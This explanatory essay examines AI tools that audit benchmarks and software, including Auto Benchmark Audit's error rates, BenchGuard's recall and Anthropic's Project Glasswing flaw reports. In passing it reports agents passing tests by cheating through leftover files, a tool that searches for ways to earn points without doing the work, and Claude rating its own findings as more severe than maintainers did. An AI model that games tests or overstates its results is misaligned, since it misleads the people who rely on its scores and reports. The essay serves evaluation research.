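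The auditor rates severity by estimating whether most of five experienced developers, given only the instructions, would produce something the tests accept. A clear and fair task scores 0, however hard it is. A score of 1 means a minor issue, a gap that a competent developer could fill with some work. A score of 2 means a major issue, which no amount of expertise can make up for. For example, the auditor found a major issue in a Terminal-Bench task that asked agents to run an old version of Windows in an emulator that could receive keystrokes from another program. The test looked for the emulator's control connection at one exact file path, which the instructions never gave.

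### What the 25.7 percent means

Wang and colleagues ran the static audit with Claude Opus 4.7 on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The benchmarks came from recent model announcements and NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The auditor reported at least one major issue in 8,819 tasks, or 25.7 percent, and only minor issues in another 15.1 percent.

The rate of major issues was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2 percent, and highest in safety and alignment, at 42.2 percent. The rate was 14.1 percent in coding and 41.5 percent in medicine. A mathematics problem usually has a numerical answer that a program can compare with the key. Safety benchmarks often rely on a language model or a scoring guide to judge an answer, so more can go wrong.

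The team checked 56 of the major findings by hand and found that 73 percent were right and 91 percent were at least partly right. If the 73 percent held across all the benchmarks, removing false alarms would lower the overall rate from 25.7 to about 19 percent. But all 56 findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of them about safety or medicine, so the check provides little evidence about the fields with the highest rates. In four of the 22 safety benchmarks, the auditor flagged at least 88 percent of the tasks it read. Each of those benchmarks may have one serious fault that affects nearly every task, or the auditor may have repeated the same mistake hundreds of times.

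The auditor also misses faults. The table compares its static results with what people found in three benchmarks that they had examined closely.

| Benchmark | Tasks the auditor rated major | Major or minor | Tasks that people judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4% | 11% | 16% (OpenAI) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 12% | 31% | 27% to 34% (OpenAI, with AI help) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6% | 27% | 31% (its maintainers) |

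In each benchmark, people found more than twice as many faulty tasks as the auditor rated major. Including minor issues nearly closes the gap for Pro and Terminal-Bench, though people and the auditor may have flagged different tasks. The auditor also does better when it has more to read. On average, its static audit rated as major only 53 percent of the major issues it found in trajectory mode.

The 25.7 percent is therefore a machine's estimate, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

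### Estimating what everyone missed

Terminal-Bench provides the best evidence of how much the tool misses, because its maintainers worked out their repairs without seeing the tool's findings. Wang and colleagues started from proposed repairs to 22 tasks (the maintainers eventually repaired 28). They set four tasks aside and divided the repairs to the other 18 into 21 issues.

The tool, running in trajectory mode with the older Claude Opus 4.6, found 14 of the 21 known issues, a recall of 67 percent. It partly matched three more. The team excluded four tasks, but in two of them the maintainers had fixed a shortage of memory, which can make a capable agent fail. Counting those two as misses would lower recall to 61 percent.

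Precision, the share of findings that are correct, is harder to measure because a finding that isn't on the maintainers' list may still be right. Of the 24 findings the team compared with the list, 14 (58 percent) matched exactly. The tool also flagged 11 tasks that the proposed repairs didn't touch. The team reviewed the tool's 11 findings on the seven of those tasks with major issues and judged eight right, one partly right and two wrong.

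So the maintainers had 21 issues, the tool had at least 22 correct ones (14 plus 8), and 14 were on both lists. Together they had found 29. If the searches were independent, the two-team method estimates the total $N$ by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap:

$$N\approx\frac{21\times 22}{14}=33.$$

By this estimate, about four issues escaped both searches.

The counts agree with the paper's detailed list of issues, except for one of the maintainers' 21, a test that downloads material from GitHub whenever it runs. According to the list, the maintainers' repairs did not address it. If only the tool is credited with finding it, the maintainers have 20 issues, the overlap is 13 and the estimate is 34. Including partial matches gives 32, so these choices hardly change the estimate.

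The assumption that the two searches are independent matters much more. Suppose Terminal-Bench had 60 issues, neither search could find 30 of them, and each search had a 70 percent chance of finding any one of the rest. Each search would then find about 21 issues, with about 15 in common, which is close to what happened. The formula would estimate a total of about 30, half the true number.

The true total is probably above 33, because the maintainers and the tool are likely to have missed some of the same issues. Many of the maintainers' repairs began with user reports, and users are most likely to complain when a capable agent fails. The tool read records of agents' attempts, where unfair failures are also easier to notice than undeserved passes. Both searches were therefore poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy to pass. One of the four issues the tool missed completely was leftover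 files in the environment that let agents pass by cheating.

### Five models reading the same tasks

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a simpler tool called BenchGuard. It puts a task's instructions, reference solution, tests and environment into a single request and asks a model to look for contradictions between them. Another tool, BenchJack, searches benchmarks for ways an agent could earn points without doing the work.

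Using BenchGuard with five models to audit 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BixBench benchmark cost $14.38, or about 29 cents per task, and took less than 12 minutes. Auto Benchmark Audit, whose auditor explores the files itself, costs about 60 cents per task with one model.

Tu and colleagues also ran BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, which nine subject experts had helped to validate. It found 12 defects, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions named one data file but the reference solution used another. In a second, the instructions required molecules in a chemical notation, but the test checked for drug names. A reviewer would have missed this mismatch by reading only the instructions or only the test.

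BixBench allows a fairer test of recall, because independent experts had already corrected 24 issues in the 50 tasks. The best single model found 13 of them, and the five models together found 20. Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 using the same best model, but two more issues are too few to show that the more elaborate tool is better. Tu and colleagues used a language model to judge which findings matched the experts' corrections. When they repeated the judging with two other models, the combined total fell from 20 to 19 with one and 17 with the other.

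People and models sometimes missed different things. One reference program dropped two samples, which the instructions didn't mention. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not corrected it. None of the models noticed that the term "frequency ratio" in another task was ambiguous.

The results also allow a rough test of whether the models share blind spots. Individually they missed between 11 and 16 of the 24 issues. If their misses had been independent, the chance that all five would miss a given issue would have been

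$$\frac{13}{24}\times\frac{15}{24}\times\frac{12}{24}\times\frac{11}{24}\times\frac{16}{24}\approx 0.05,$$

so they would together have missed about one issue. They missed four. Chance could explain part of the difference, but some issues were probably hard for every model. Adding a sixth model would then help less than its own recall suggests.

An AI auditor can also share the weaknesses of the models a benchmark tests. Suppose most models make the same mistake on a hard physics question. An auditor that also makes it will report that the correct answer key is wrong. If the maintainers then delete the question, the models that failed it will score higher without having improved. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks that their trajectory audit rated major, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2 to 84.1 percent. Much of that rise may come from removing faulty tasks, but removing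 hard, fair tasks would also raise scores, so the rise is not evidence that the auditor was right.

BenchGuard's output also shows how many false alarms people have to sort through. The five models produced 383 findings for the 50 BixBench tasks, including repeats. Of these, 111 at least partly matched the experts' corrections. Another 24 pointed to what looked like real contradictions in five tasks. The other 248 were mostly generic complaints about scoring, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information the agents already had. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 findings that the experts' list didn't cover in less than an hour, because each came with its evidence and most were easy to dismiss. They still recommend that a person approve every repair, since changing a task can change what it measures.

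### More findings than people can handle

Flaws in software usually take much longer to assess. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to find security flaws in important software. By 2 November, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them.

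Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody altered the details. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, only 15 more than in early September, although the number of candidates had grown by almost 12,000. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that, by VulnCheck's count, maintainers had received reports of another 4,866.

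The figure of 217 probably understates how many flaws have been patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures, points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws patched by maintainers, of which only 217 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells vulnerability data. Still, 629 is only 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic says it has reported. That share should rise, since many reports were recent and patches take time.

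Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. It had reviewed about 6,000 in six months. At that rate, the 31,590 candidates still unreviewed in November would take more than two and a half years to review, even if the models found nothing new.

Maintainers now do some of this work. Anthropic sent them 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without independent review, often because they had asked to receive everything. Duplicates add to the load. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

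### Why the same tool can be right 94 percent or 24 percent of the time

The security firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but curl's maintainers confirmed only 24 percent of the 25 Anthropic reports they had decided on by early November. According to VulnCheck, they had received 34 reports, of which they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided.

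Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Anthropic's figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The firms also prioritized the most serious findings, so their 6,376 are not a random sample.

Another likely reason is that curl has fewer flaws left to find. A tool might detect 80 percent of the flawed functions in a program and raise a false alarm on 1 percent of the sound ones. In a program with 1,000 functions, 50 of them flawed, it would report 40 real flaws and about 10 false alarms, so 80 percent of its reports would be right. If earlier checks had left only five flawed functions, the same tool would report four real flaws and about 10 false alarms, so only 29 percent of its reports would be right and the rest would waste the maintainers' time. Similarly, an auditor that is useful on a new benchmark will produce mostly false alarms once people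 have repaired the real faults.

Maintainers also have to judge how much a flaw matters, which depends on how people use the program. In one analysis that KIberblick quotes, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. In late October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and asked people to post them publicly instead.

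Careful checking before a report goes out seems to help. KIberblick, which runs its own small AI search for flaws, confirms each one before contacting the maintainers and includes a way to reproduce it. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and about 80 percent now have fixes. However, KIberblick is describing its own service, and 15 projects are far easier to look after than the 680 on Anthropic's list.

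### Whether anyone will audit obscure artifacts

Cheap auditing could reach artifacts that people have ignored, but only if somebody chooses to audit them. Anthropic offers maintainers free scans. According to its *OSS Scanner* page, the company looks for established projects that are critical to security, and considers signs of popularity such as the number of users. New projects typically don't qualify. These criteria are a sensible way to protect as many people as possible, but they direct more scrutiny to software that already receives the most.

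Wang and colleagues instead audited every benchmark from the 2025 NeurIPS track that fit their scope, regardless of citation count. Many of these had probably never had an outside audit. The team also released its findings, so the makers of all 168 benchmarks can see what the auditor reported about their tasks.

Acting on those findings will cost much more than producing them. At 60 cents per task, auditing a 500-task benchmark costs about $300. If the auditor flags a quarter of the tasks as having major issues and a person needs 15 minutes to assess each, the review takes about 31 hours. In the volunteer's dilemma, $c$ is the full cost of a check, including this review, so cheap AI reading removes only part of it. A benchmark's makers are in the best position to do the remaining work, because they know what each task was meant to test and can repair it before anyone relies on the scores.

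AI auditors would also make it affordable to study a random sample of benchmarks. Auditing 100 tasks from each of 200 benchmarks would cost about $12,000. Checking 300 of the findings by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take about two weeks, and people would also need to inspect some of the tasks the auditor passed to see what it missed. Unlike the 25.7 percent figure, the result would come with measured rates of false alarms and misses for both obscure and famous benchmarks.
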